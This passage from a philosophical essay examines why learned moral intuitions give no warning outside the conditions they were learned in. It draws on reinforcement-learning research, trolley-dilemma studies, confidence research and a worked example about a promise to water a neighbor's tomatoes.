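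Goodman's difficulty becomes more manageable because, although two cases differ in countless respects, only the differences that bear on a background condition count. Dale's worry about self-measurement becomes smaller too. Whether the owner is sane and how many people an act affects are facts about the world, which a person can investigate once it occurs to him to ask, even though he may have no idea how much conscious processing his brain is doing or how familiar a problem is to him.

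## Why a learned intuition gives no warning outside its range

People often don't ask whether an intuition fits the situation, because nothing in the feeling prompts them to. The man looking after his friend's weapons feels the usual urge to return them, just as strongly, even though the friend has gone mad. The best-developed explanation comes from research on how animals learn from reward. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently applied that research to moral judgment in 2013, and Greene built his 2017 paper on their idea.

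### Two ways to learn a maze

Greene explains the idea with a rat looking for cheese. One kind of rat explores the maze and forms an internal map of it, with the cheese marked. When it comes back, it uses the map to find the turns that lead there. Computer scientists call this *model-based* learning, because the animal predicts the consequences of its actions from a model of how its world works. Someone who understands what each lever on a machine does also has such a model and can plan with it.

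Another kind of rat has no map. It once turned right out of a red room and found cheese, so the next time it is in the red room, it feels an urge to turn right. This is *model-free* learning, in which the animal attaches value directly to an action in a setting, based on how much reward that action brought before. Such a rat can still learn a long route. Once the red room has led to cheese, reaching the red room becomes rewarding too. If the rat got there by turning left out of a blue room, it comes to feel good about turning left in the blue room. Eventually it can follow a chain of urges from the entrance to the cheese without knowing where it is going.

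Neither method is better in general. A map takes memory to store and time to search, and each step of planning can introduce a mistake. The model-free rat only has to do whatever feels best at the moment. But if someone moves the cheese or blocks a passage, the rat with the map can correct it and plan a new route, while the model-free rat has to start learning over, with its old habits getting in the way.

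Cushman (2013) illustrates the difference with an experiment. Experimenters keep a rat hungry and train it to press a lever for food. They then take it out of the apparatus and let it eat until it has no interest in food. Psychologists call this *devaluation*, because it makes the food worthless to the rat. When the experimenters put the rat straight back, under some conditions it starts pressing the lever again, although a rat that pressed to get food would now have no reason to. Cushman's explanation is that the rat presses because it attaches the highest value to that action, not because it expects food.

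Greene describes a similar experiment in which the food starts to make the rats sick a few hours after they eat it. Rats with little training soon stop eating it, while rats with a long-established habit may need several bouts of nausea. If moral habits work the same way, the intuitions people have practiced most will be the slowest to adjust when circumstances change.

People have such habits as well. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes going down to his cellar to replace a burned-out bulb and flipping the light switch on the way. He knows the light doesn't work, but starting down the stairs triggers the habit.

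### What the stored value leaves out

A simple version of the model-free rule shows why the habit survives. Let *Q* be the value that the rat attaches to pressing the lever, *r* the reward from the latest press, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single experience counts. After each press, the rat replaces *Q* with

*Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*).

Suppose that *Q* starts at 0, *a* is 0.1 and every press brings a reward of 1. After *n* presses, *Q* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.96 after 30 presses. A model-based rat instead multiplies the probability that pressing will bring food by what food is worth to it now. Once it is full, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, so it doesn't press the lever. The model-free rat's *Q* is still 0.96. Only further presses that bring nothing it wants can lower *Q*, and it takes seven of them to bring it below 0.5.

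*Q* summarizes the results of 30 presses but doesn't record why they produced food. Suppose food came out only because a technician filled the hopper every morning. *Q* would have reached the same 0.96 if the hopper had never needed filling. On a day when the technician stays home, the rat feels the same urge to press, because its stored value contains no information about the technician. The technician is a background condition for the rat, just as the owner's sanity is for the man with the weapons.

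This argument has a limit. A model-free learner attaches value to an action in a setting, so it tracks the features by which it recognizes that setting. A rat that learned to turn right in a red room may feel no urge to do so in a green one. A learned response can therefore weaken when a case looks strange. But it keeps its full strength when the case differs only in ways the learner never learned to notice, which is when people most need a warning.

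The strength of the urge reflects how well or badly the action turned out before. The simple rule does not separately track how closely the present case resembles the earlier ones, so a person who takes a strong feeling as a sign that it applies is misreading it. Artificial neural networks have a related weakness, since they can give confident answers about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

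Greene distinguishes how flexible an intuition is while it forms from how flexible it is when someone uses it. While it forms, an intuition may draw on many years of varied experience, and it can go on changing. Railton suggests, for example, that many Americans changed their feelings about same-sex marriage as relatives, friends and co-workers came out to them. But at the moment of decision, people have only the intuitions they have learned so far, so they can refuse to act on a feeling of horror but can't make it go away.

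### Good data and good feedback

According to Greene, learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has, at a minimum, data that represent the problems he will later face and feedback that matches his values. A man who goes fishing with an instructor may see every kind of fish in the bay, but he will learn to catch the wrong ones if the instructor praises him for catching them.

Greene illustrates bad feedback with a rat whose favorite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. The rat's surroundings haven't changed and its training is perfectly representative, yet every meal teaches it to eat more of what will kill it. People get much of their feedback from other people's approval. Greene suggests that someone may learn from the people around him that believing in climate change, or doubting it, brings no rewards, whatever the facts are.

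The two failures call for different remedies. An intuition learned from unrepresentative data can be excellent in familiar cases and fail in unfamiliar ones, so it helps to recognize when a case is unfamiliar. An intuition learned from bad feedback is wrong even in the most familiar cases, as it was for people in the slave-holding societies Harsanyi discusses, so recognizing novelty would not have helped them. People feel the same certainty in both situations.

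### Reactions to pretend violence

If people attach value directly to actions, they should recoil from a violent act even when they know it will hurt nobody. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 108 volunteers aged 18 to 35. One group performed five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed his rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements that didn't imitate violence, such as slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Before each attack, the experimenter stressed that it was pretend and would do no harm.

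The researchers measured resistance to blood flow in the volunteers' vessels, which tends to rise with unpleasant stress. While the volunteers thought about what was coming, resistance rose by an average of 75 units in those about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to make harmless movements. The difference appeared at the first reading, before anyone had done or seen anything. Concern for the victim cannot easily explain the gap between attacking and watching, because both groups expected the same outcome.

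The result is suggestive, although measurements varied widely within each group and the researchers excluded physiological data from 33 volunteers, mainly because of faulty equipment, mistakes or impossible readings. Those who watched also reported feeling about as bad afterwards as those who attacked, so the distinct effect of doing the act appeared in the blood vessels but not in reported mood. The volunteers' bodies reacted even though the experimenter had told them the act was harmless and they believed it, which is the finding most relevant to the question of warnings.

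The experiment does not show how the volunteers acquired their aversion, because an inborn dread of violence could produce the same readings as a learned one. A stress reaction is also not a moral judgment, since presumably nobody thought it wrong to hit a plastic pipe. Across the three groups, people with stronger reactions were somewhat less willing to approve of harming one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people), but taking part in the pretend attacks did not change the volunteers' average answers.

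Ayars (2016) turns this gap into a general objection to Cushman's theory. In *Can model free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars points out that people learn to dislike many actions without thinking them immoral, so moral judgment must involve something more. The theory also needs unsupported assumptions to explain why intentions matter. There was also little evidence for one of its central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments if everything else is equal. This last gap is the most serious here, because the idea of a training range implies the same prediction. The learning account of moral aversion is therefore plausible but still lacks some of the most direct evidence it needs.

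Cushman and colleagues add that if the look and feel of an action trigger the aversion, a harmful action without them may not trigger it at all. Their examples are signing an order for torture and pressing a button that releases a bomb. The reaction to the rubber knife is a false alarm, but signing the torture order calmly would be a more disturbing error, a failure to react to real harm. The person signing may know exactly what will follow and still feel no aversion, because he has signed his name thousands of times without hurting anyone.

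### The footbridge dilemma

Greene uses the same mechanism to explain why most people refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge. The pusher deliberately uses muscular force against the victim's body. People learn from experience and from watching others that such actions cause pain and bring punishment, so they come to recoil from the action itself. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) presents a questionnaire that measures this recoil separately from sympathy for the victim. Greene cites the paper as evidence that people condemn the push because of how they feel about that kind of act, independently of its overall results. Few people have had painful experiences with railroad switches, which would explain why throwing one feels less terrible.

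In ordinary life, pushing people off bridges reliably does harm. In this dilemma, however, the push is stipulated to have the best possible result, saving four more lives than it takes. The stored aversion cannot adjust to this, because it never contained a prediction about outcomes that could now change. Greene compares people who consult their feelings about such a case to rats that learned one maze and are running another. He concludes that these feelings are poor evidence against moral theories that favor pushing.

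Part of this conclusion is sound. If someone would feel the same horror whether or not the push saved anyone, he can't use the horror to judge whether saving five people justifies the push. But it doesn't follow that he should push. Many people believe it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, whatever the result, and the stipulation doesn't answer that objection. For them, the case is still within the range of the aversion. Greene can call the training data bad only by assuming that violence is wrong because of its usual consequences. As Berker pointed out about Greene's earlier work, such an assumption has to come from moral argument.

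Thinking for longer does not necessarily correct a misplaced intuition either. Greene notes that a person who carefully weighs a bad intuition against good reasons may arrive at a compromise, or may follow the intuition anyway if it is strong. Deliberation helps if the person also understands how that intuition is likely to go wrong.

### Railton's defense of intuition

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, sees moral intuitions as the work of a flexible learning system that constantly updates its picture of what is good and bad in a situation, rather than as preset reactions to triggers. Greene retells Railton's main illustration, a fictional defense lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence in her usual detached, meticulous style, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she drops that style, looks each juror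 in the eye and speaks from the heart, and she wins. Her intuition signaled that her habits were failing, a kind of warning that a model-free habit cannot give.

Railton's 2017 paper supports this view with studies in which rats seem much less driven by habit. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through it, concentrating on the less explored parts, and begins to put together shortcuts the rat has never taken. When the rat reaches a fork, activity in its mental map runs ahead down each path. Railton thinks that human intuitions often come from similar models of people and their actions. We notice only the result, much as native speakers can hear that a sentence is odd without being able to say why.

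A model of this kind can reflect what might have happened as well as what did. Railton makes this point by comparing Mark and Julie with people playing Russian roulette, who act badly even if everyone survives.

Railton also argues that a model-free habit should fade. If his cellar light stayed broken for weeks, he would stop flipping the switch. But philosophers who have thought about trolley problems for years still feel that pushing someone is worse than throwing a switch. His students' first reactions to self-driving cars were much less stable. Only 38 percent wanted a car to save five pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its rider. After they noticed that most of them had been imagining themselves inside the car, the figure rose to 57 percent, and a week later to 63 percent.

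The comparison with the cellar is weaker than it looks, because Railton gets a disappointing result each time he flips the switch for the broken light. Philosophers never push someone and then see five workers survive, and violence still has bad results in the rest of their lives, so a model-free aversion to violence could easily survive years of reading about trolleys.

Railton's best evidence comes from new dilemmas he gave his introductory ethics students. In Bus, a suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus as a large man is getting off. A passenger can save five people by pushing the man into the bomber, so that both fall to the sidewalk and die there. In Beckon, someone can stop a trolley by beckoning to a large man, who will step in front of it. In Wave, someone can wave five workers off the track, but a sixth person will see the gesture and step into the trolley's path. Railton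 also asked the students whether they would trust a roommate or friend more or less after learning that the person had done each of these things.

| Case | Students who said one should act | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

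Most students accepted the push in Bus and rejected the gesture in Beckon, the opposite of what we would expect if a stored aversion to violent pushing decided the matter. Although 41 percent of the students thought one should push the man off the footbridge, none would trust a friend more for having done it. Railton infers that their intuitions were partly about what sort of person could bring himself to push.

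That would help to explain why the feeling persists. An intuition about character may be quite accurate, since a person who readily throws a stranger off a bridge probably is dangerous. But the dilemma is about a single act whose results are certain. This comes close to Greene's own description of such intuitions as giving "the right answers to the wrong questions". Railton accepts that a bad sign about someone's character need not be a decisive reason to let five people die, and by the end of one term 56 percent of a class said that one should push.

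### Testing the new dilemmas

Greene had already replied to an earlier version of the bomber case, in which the person who pushes also saves himself. He suggested that the push may still cause a negative reaction, which the circumstances make easy to override. He added that he would feel better about letting the man fall into the bomber than about pushing him. He may be right, but people's answers alone can't confirm it, because they would give the same answer whether they overrode an aversion or felt none. A test would have to measure the reaction separately, as the experiment with the rubber knife did.

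Railton's polls were also informal, with only 30 to 45 students answering most questions, and the students saw one another's results. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, tested the cases more carefully. They noticed that Beckon and Wave differ in the role of the man's death as well as in the gesture. In Beckon, his death is the means of stopping the trolley, while in Wave it is a side effect of warning the others. They wrote a second version of each case with these roles reversed and gave all four to 305 students at the University of Limerick. The gesture made no difference to whether students thought the person should act. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), students rated the act 3.2 on average when the death was a means and 5.0 when it was a side effect.

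McHugh and colleagues then gave a wider set of dilemmas to 2,213 people, most of them in Ireland, Britain and the United States. In their statistical model, about 79 percent approve of acting when the death is a side effect and nobody uses force on the victim. Approval falls to 67 percent with force alone, 55 percent when the death is a means but nobody uses force, and 47 percent with both. In the Bus dilemma, 56 percent still approved of the push when the death was a means.

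These results are hard to explain if people simply attach values to bodily movements. When the same gesture leads to the same number of deaths, people judge it differently according to how the death contributes to the rescue, which requires some grasp of cause and effect. A mixture of the two kinds of learning could produce this pattern. People might use a causal model to recognize that someone is using another person's death, and then feel an aversion they have learned to attach to such acts. McHugh and colleagues say their findings count against only a narrow version of Greene's theory, one that emphasizes personal force. People may find it more upsetting to use a death than to cause one as a side effect, but the researchers did not measure emotions.

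### When an intuition does use a model

Greene concedes in a footnote that some moral intuitions may be model-based. Rats navigate by internal maps without conscious reasoning, and people effortlessly understand new sentences and predict how objects will move. If moral intuitions draw on such models, they may lack some of the limits of a stored value. They could respond at once to a change that the model includes, as the lawyer responded to her jury.

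He doubts that they would escape all of them. A person who hears that a party has moved to another house can change her route immediately. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, she could learn the new rules, but the newly correct sentences would go on sounding wrong. Her sense of what sounds right comes from an unconscious model that she can't correct directly. The poisoned rat has a similar problem even if it has an excellent map of the maze. The map doesn't show the poison, so the rat expects a good meal and goes to get it.

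This answers much of Railton's challenge about warnings. A model can alert someone to a change in anything it represents, which a stored value can't do, but it can't alert them to a fact it leaves out. The lawyer had learned to follow juries' moods through years of experience with them, while the man with the weapons had no such experience of owners losing their sanity.

Greene and Railton agree about more than their tone suggests. Greene accepts that intuitions come largely from sophisticated learning, and has given up his earlier suggestion that the horror of pushing someone comes from an inborn response specific to that kind of harm. Railton wrote in 2014 that "statistical learning and empathy are not magic", and that narrow or biased experience will produce narrow or biased responses. Greene compares their position to that of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who set out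 to debate expert intuition and found that they largely agreed. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* draws a similar lesson, that philosophers still need a reason to trust a particular intuition, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

Railton and Greene differ over how often the limits of learned intuition matter. Railton's examples mostly involve people who share a way of life and have plenty of experience to draw on. Greene is more concerned with public controversies and philosophical puzzles. He changes the lawyer's story by giving her an even more perceptive opponent, a prosecutor who senses the jurors' racial fears and exploits them to get an innocent man convicted. The prosecutor's intuitions about the jury are superb, but they give him no sign that he is doing wrong.

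Greene also imagines a thoughtful rat in the devaluation experiment. She feels as strongly as ever that she must press the lever, and she knows from experience that such feelings are usually worth following. But she can see that pressing it does nobody any good, so she stops, a little uneasily.

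## Signs by which a person can notice an out-of-range case

Greene's thoughtful rat can stop pressing the lever because she knows she is full, but people in an out-of-range case often have no fact that obvious. They might look for a warning in how sure they feel, in other people's disagreement, in their own failure to find reasons, or in answers that change with the wording of the question. People can identify some out-of-range cases with each of these signs, but all of them tend to be unreliable when nearly everyone shares the mistaken response. A slower method is to ask what the response depends on.

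### Confidence

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were remarkably good, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad ones. They agreed that the surroundings must contain dependable cues and that the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive, because sick infants show early signs that the nurses have learned to recognize from experience. Stock traders lack such cues because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information.

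Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can't tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

Experts have particular trouble recognizing the limits of their competence because their skill is uneven. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, although both are part of the job. Kahneman and Klein allow that a good doctor can often tell when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. But to notice that her own judgment has a poor basis, she would have to detect something odd in her thinking rather than in the patient, and even experts do this badly. Engineers and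 weather forecasters are better at declining questions outside their field, and Kahneman and Klein point out that they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. People who make moral judgments seldom get such feedback or bear such consequences. Someone who advises a friend to stay in a marriage may never find out whether it was good advice.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, found that students were more confident of the answer most of them chose, and chose it faster, whether it was right or wrong. He gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, including many deceptive ones, and asked them to estimate the chance that each of their answers was right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent. On the 35 questions that a clear majority got right, students were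 more confident when they were right (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.47). On the 13 questions that a clear majority got wrong, they were more confident when they were wrong (the correlation was −0.24). On those 13, they gave themselves a 69 percent chance of being right, on average, but were right 23 percent of the time.

Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, suggest that people answer a question by drawing a few considerations from a largely shared pool and choosing the answer that most of them favor. The more those considerations agree, the more confident people feel. Suppose that 80 percent of the pool favors one answer and that each person draws five considerations at random. About 94 percent of people will then choose that answer, with an average of 4.1 of their five considerations supporting their choice. The other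 6 percent will have an average of only 3.1 supporting theirs. The majority will therefore feel surer, whether or not its answer is true.

The man with the weapons is in this position. He remembers returning tools, books and money, and all of these memories support returning the weapons. His certainty comes from that agreement, which would be the same if his friend were sane.

Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can repeat Koriat's experiment exactly with them. But Koriat and Adiv also apply their theory to social attitudes and beliefs, which have no answer key either. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) trace the greater speed and confidence of majority responses to the same shared pool. If moral confidence works this way, feeling sure may only mean that a person has a uniform set of memories, so doubt is a better guide than certainty. People who feel torn, as they do when two principles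 conflict, have probably found considerations on both sides and have reason to slow down.

### Disagreement

Greene proposed that when people disagree about what to do but don't seem to disagree about the facts, the problem is probably unfamiliar\*. Freiman reports in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that Greene later advised trusting intuition in local, everyday matters and shifting toward critical reasoning in unfamiliar or controversial ones, especially those about large institutions. Greene has in mind clashes between groups with different values, and *Metamorality without Moral Truth* (Kraaijeveld and Sauer, 2018) describes the shared moral system he proposes for settling them.

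If people split 60 to 40 over whether an act is wrong, and the question has a right answer, then at least 40 percent of them have misjudged it. Some people's learned responses must have failed, although the split doesn't show whose. Agreement doesn't guarantee that those responses worked, since everyone could be making the same mistake.

Dale objects that people also disagree about familiar problems. Siblings have presumably always argued about who should look after an aging parent. They may agree on every fact and still disagree, because each would benefit from a different answer or because one cares more about equal shares and another about who has the most time. Greene could reply that a sign may be useful even if it raises some false alarms. Whether disagreement is a useful sign depends on how much more often people disagree about unfamiliar\* problems than about familiar\* ones, and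 nobody can measure that without another way to tell the two apart.

Missed cases are a more serious problem. Most people in Harsanyi's slave-holding societies agreed with their neighbors. Koriat's results suggest that missed cases will be common, since people feel surest of the responses they share with others. Someone who feels certain and then finds that his neighbors agree has learned less than he thinks, because the same upbringing may explain both his certainty and their agreement.

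Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different training ranges. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), the philosopher Michael Huemer describes a detective who questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Four report four different license plates for the getaway car, and the other two report the same one. The detective can trust the number that two witnesses gave, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the two are unlikely to have matched by chance. The match would mean little if they had talked beforehand. Agreement among people raised in the same society is weak evidence for a similar reason, because they did not form their intuitions independently.

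Disagreement is also more informative when it is new. If two sisters have always agreed about returning what they borrow, but disagree about returning weapons to a friend who has gone mad, one of them has probably noticed something the other has missed. They can find out what it is by asking each other.

### Having no reasons to give

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story of Mark and Julie, siblings who sleep together once, to rule out the usual objections. The two use both pills and a condom, enjoy the night, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. According to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), Haidt's team put the story to 31 students at the University of Virginia, and 20 percent at first said that the siblings had done nothing wrong. An interviewer then argued against every reason the others gave, but the figure rose only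 to 32 percent. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

Dumbfounding seems to be a good sign that a case is out of range. If every reason a person can find for his response refers to something the case lacks, the conditions that made the response reliable may no longer hold.

Royzman and his colleagues suspected that the students did have reasons. They gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked them to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average. The claim that their relationship would not suffer scored 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

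The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their minds, but most dropped reasons they had given earlier. Of the 21, 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the night would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

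In a third study, only 14 of 53 students both accepted that the night was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had said that the siblings did wrong. One of the four explained that he had only been describing the prevailing norm, two removed the contradiction by changing one of their answers, and the last kept his disapproval without being able to defend it. Royzman and his colleagues count this as one dumbfounded person in 53, which may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the 53 never lacked a reason. Only three students personally disapproved without an apparent reason, and one of them was dumbfounded, but three people are too few to estimate a rate.

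The students' disbelief may come from their disapproval. Royzman and his colleagues mention evidence that people who see an act as wrong quickly infer that it does harm. Either way, many readers were judging a story in which incest does its usual damage to a family, although Haidt had removed that damage. Churchland's account would predict this, since a trained network assimilates an unusual input to the nearest prototype. A reader who does this may have excellent reasons for his verdict, but they apply to the ordinary case.

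A lack of reasons can also be a false alarm, because people can't always explain even their best intuitions. When researchers first asked the neonatal nurses how they recognized infections, the nurses couldn't say. Careful interviews about particular infants eventually revealed a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. People can also have a reason ready when a case is out of range. The man with the weapons can immediately say that he should return them because they belong to his friend.

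### Answers that shift with order and wording

If someone's verdict on a case changes with the order in which he hears the cases, an irrelevant fact has influenced at least one of his answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for such changes in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case someone threw a switch, and in the other someone either pushed a person into the trolley's path or dropped him there through a trapdoor.

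Participants rated throwing the switch 3.2 on average when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent gave both acts the same rating when the switch case came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second.

Wording had an even larger effect. One problem described a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Participants could choose a program that would certainly save 200 or a gamble with a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79 percent chose it when they were described in terms of deaths.

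The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such a change can be reasonable, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second problem people read as much as answers to the first. The effect was smaller on the second problem, where answers were closer to an even split.

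Half of the participants were told to reflect and consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about trolley problems before the experiment. People therefore can't rely on introspection to find out whether their judgment is stable. It has to be tested, which is difficult to do alone because the first version of a question influences the answer to the second. A person could instead describe the case differently to two friends and compare what they say.

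Unstable answers are a poor guide to which cases are out of range, though, because instability shows that a response is weak, and a strong response can be steady and still out of range. The verdict on pushing hardly changed, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second. Greene suspects that the aversion to pushing is the response that people have carried beyond its range, but on this test it looks more dependable than the mild verdict on the switch. If the aversion is a stored value that years of experience have strengthened, we would expect it to be steady. Similarly, Koriat found that students who answered the same questions twice repeated popular answers more consistently than unpopular ones.

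### Checking the background conditions

Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the surroundings in which it arose and the person's chance to learn from them. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* quotes a similar rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises trusting intuition when past experience is representative of the present situation and comes with plenty of valid feedback. These are good rules, but "representative" raises Goodman's question of which likenesses count. The definition of an out-of-range case suggests a more specific check:

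1. Name the intuition, as narrowly as possible.
2. Ask what facts made it reliable in the cases where people learned it.
3. Ask which of those facts fail in the present case.
4. Predict how the verdict should change as a result, before consulting the feeling again.

Suppose Nora has promised her neighbor Paul that she will water the tomatoes in his garden plot across town every evening for the two weeks he is away. On the fourth day, a hailstorm destroys the plants. That evening, Nora still feels she ought to go.

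Nora feels she should drive over and water the plot because she said she would. To find out what made such intuitions reliable, she can ask why people are generally right to keep promises. Royzman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, note that the rule against breaking promises may rest on the benefits everyone gets from the practice of keeping them. Nora can think of other conditions too.

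| What usually makes it right to keep a promise | After the hailstorm | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| The other person benefits from the act | Fails, because the plants are dead | No reason to water them |
| The other person is counting on it | Partly holds, because Paul believes his plants are in good hands | She should tell him soon |
| People learn whether they can trust the promiser | Holds | She shouldn't stop in secret |
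| The other person can release the promiser | Holds, because Paul has a phone | She should ask before deciding for him |

Nora therefore predicts that her duty to water the plot will end but that she will still owe Paul a call. This is more useful than just deciding whether the promise binds her, and it gives her something to compare with her feelings. If Paul tells her not to bother and she still feels guilty that evening, the guilt is like Railton's hand on the switch of the broken light. If the hail had spared half the plants, watering would still do some good and she should go.

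Some people will object that the first row misunderstands promises, because a promise gives Paul a claim on Nora that only he can give up, whether or not he gains anything from it. Nora doesn't have to settle this, since she should call him on either view. But the disagreement matters for a man who promised his dying aunt that he would wind her clock every Sunday, if nobody is left who cares about it. He can stop if promises matter only because of the good they do, but he may have to continue if they create claims that only the other person can release. He can use the check to locate this disagreement, but he will need a moral argument to resolve it.

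This method avoids much of Dale's worry about self-knowledge, because Nora can investigate plants and phones without having to measure how familiar the problem is to her. It can also find cases that the other signs miss. Even though the plants are dead, a whole town might feel sure that she should keep watering them, agree about it, and give the same answer however anyone phrased the question.

### Where the check fails

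Nora can check only the conditions she thinks of. The man with the weapons might have gone through the same steps, listed his friend's ownership and his own promise to return them, and found that both still held, without thinking of his friend's sanity. Conditions that have never varied are the hardest to think of, and a learned response goes most wrong when one of them fails.

One partial remedy is Klein's *premortem* method from business planning, which Kahneman also endorses. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Treating the failure as certain is meant to help people think of more criticisms. If the keeper imagined that he had returned the weapons and bitterly regretted it, he would probably think of his friend's state of mind fairly soon. Someone who has seen the rule fail may think of it even sooner, so it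 also helps to ask people with different experience, as the interviewers did with the nurses. Even with both methods, the list may be incomplete.

The second step can also go wrong, because explanations of why an intuition arose are often guesses, as they are for the aversion to incest. Hare's warning about "cooking" applies here too. If Nora is tired and wants to stay home, she can easily invent a history for her sense of duty that makes it seem irrelevant tonight.

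It helps to ask whether following an intuition would still have its usual effect if a certain fact were different, instead of asking where the intuition came from. Evidence about the present can often answer the first question. For example, a person can see that returning weapons to a madman would go badly without knowing how people came to feel that they should return property.

Finally, people may identify a failed condition and go on judging as if it held. Royzman and his colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better, or worse, firefighters. The researchers then told them that this evidence was completely discredited, but the participants' judgments hardly changed. The prediction should therefore come before a second look at the feeling, because a person who waits to see whether the feeling has changed may mistake its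 persistence for evidence that the condition didn't matter.

### Huemer's proposal to weight intuitions

Huemer's approach, by contrast, doesn't depend on understanding each case. He believes that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks and that people know them through intuition, but he concedes that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort many intuitions. So he proposes giving less weight to the intuitions most exposed to these influences. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and setting aside those that are peculiar to one's own culture or flatter its practices. He also recommends distrusting intuitions that favor oneself or favor behavior likely to spread one's genes.

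Street, a philosopher whom Huemer quotes, argued that if our moral judgments are contaminated, testing some against others is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer answers that people can have nonmoral grounds for doubting an intuition. Evidence that cultural programming produced someone's belief that incest is wrong gives him a reason not to rely on that belief, but no reason to think incest is permissible. Philosophers call such evidence an *undercutting defeater*, and a failed background condition works the same way. Once Nora learns that the plants are dead, her feeling that she should water them no longer counts for much, but to know what to do instead, she must also judge what she owes Paul.

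Huemer's screening can catch errors that the background check would miss. A slaveholder's belief that slavery is just is wrong even in familiar cases, but it supports his society's practices and serves his interests, so by Huemer's criteria he should distrust it. But the criteria give an intuition much the same weight wherever it applies. Nora's belief that she should keep her promises is no more self-serving after the hailstorm than before, so she can't use the criteria to notice that anything has changed.

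Huemer's criteria lead him to prefer certain abstract intuitions to intuitions about particular cases or about rules like promise-keeping. He especially trusts formal ones, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, it is also better than anything worse than the second. Abstract principles stir weaker emotions, and evolution had little opportunity to shape them. But Huemer acknowledges that people tend to accept a generalization after thinking only of typical examples. His example is the principle that if one event causes another, the second would not have happened without the first. Most people would accept it, but it fails when two assassins shoot at the same man and one bullet kills him just before the other would have. The principle seems obvious to people who haven't thought of such a case, and a moral principle can seem obvious for the same reason.

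## New technologies as a source of unprecedented cases

The hailstorm that killed Paul's tomatoes removed a background condition for only one promise. A new technology can permanently remove such a condition for a whole society. People keep the intuitions they grew up with, and years may pass before anyone notices that a condition those intuitions depended on is gone.

New technologies create in several ways situations that moral intuitions were not shaped for. Some break the link between an act and its usual effect, as when a person copies a computer program and the owner still has it. Some create a thing that no existing concept clearly fits, such as a frozen human embryo. Others change the scale or reach of an act that used to affect only a few people nearby. Most new products, such as a quieter dishwasher, do none of this and leave moral intuitions as reliable as they were.

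### Jonas on the reach of human action

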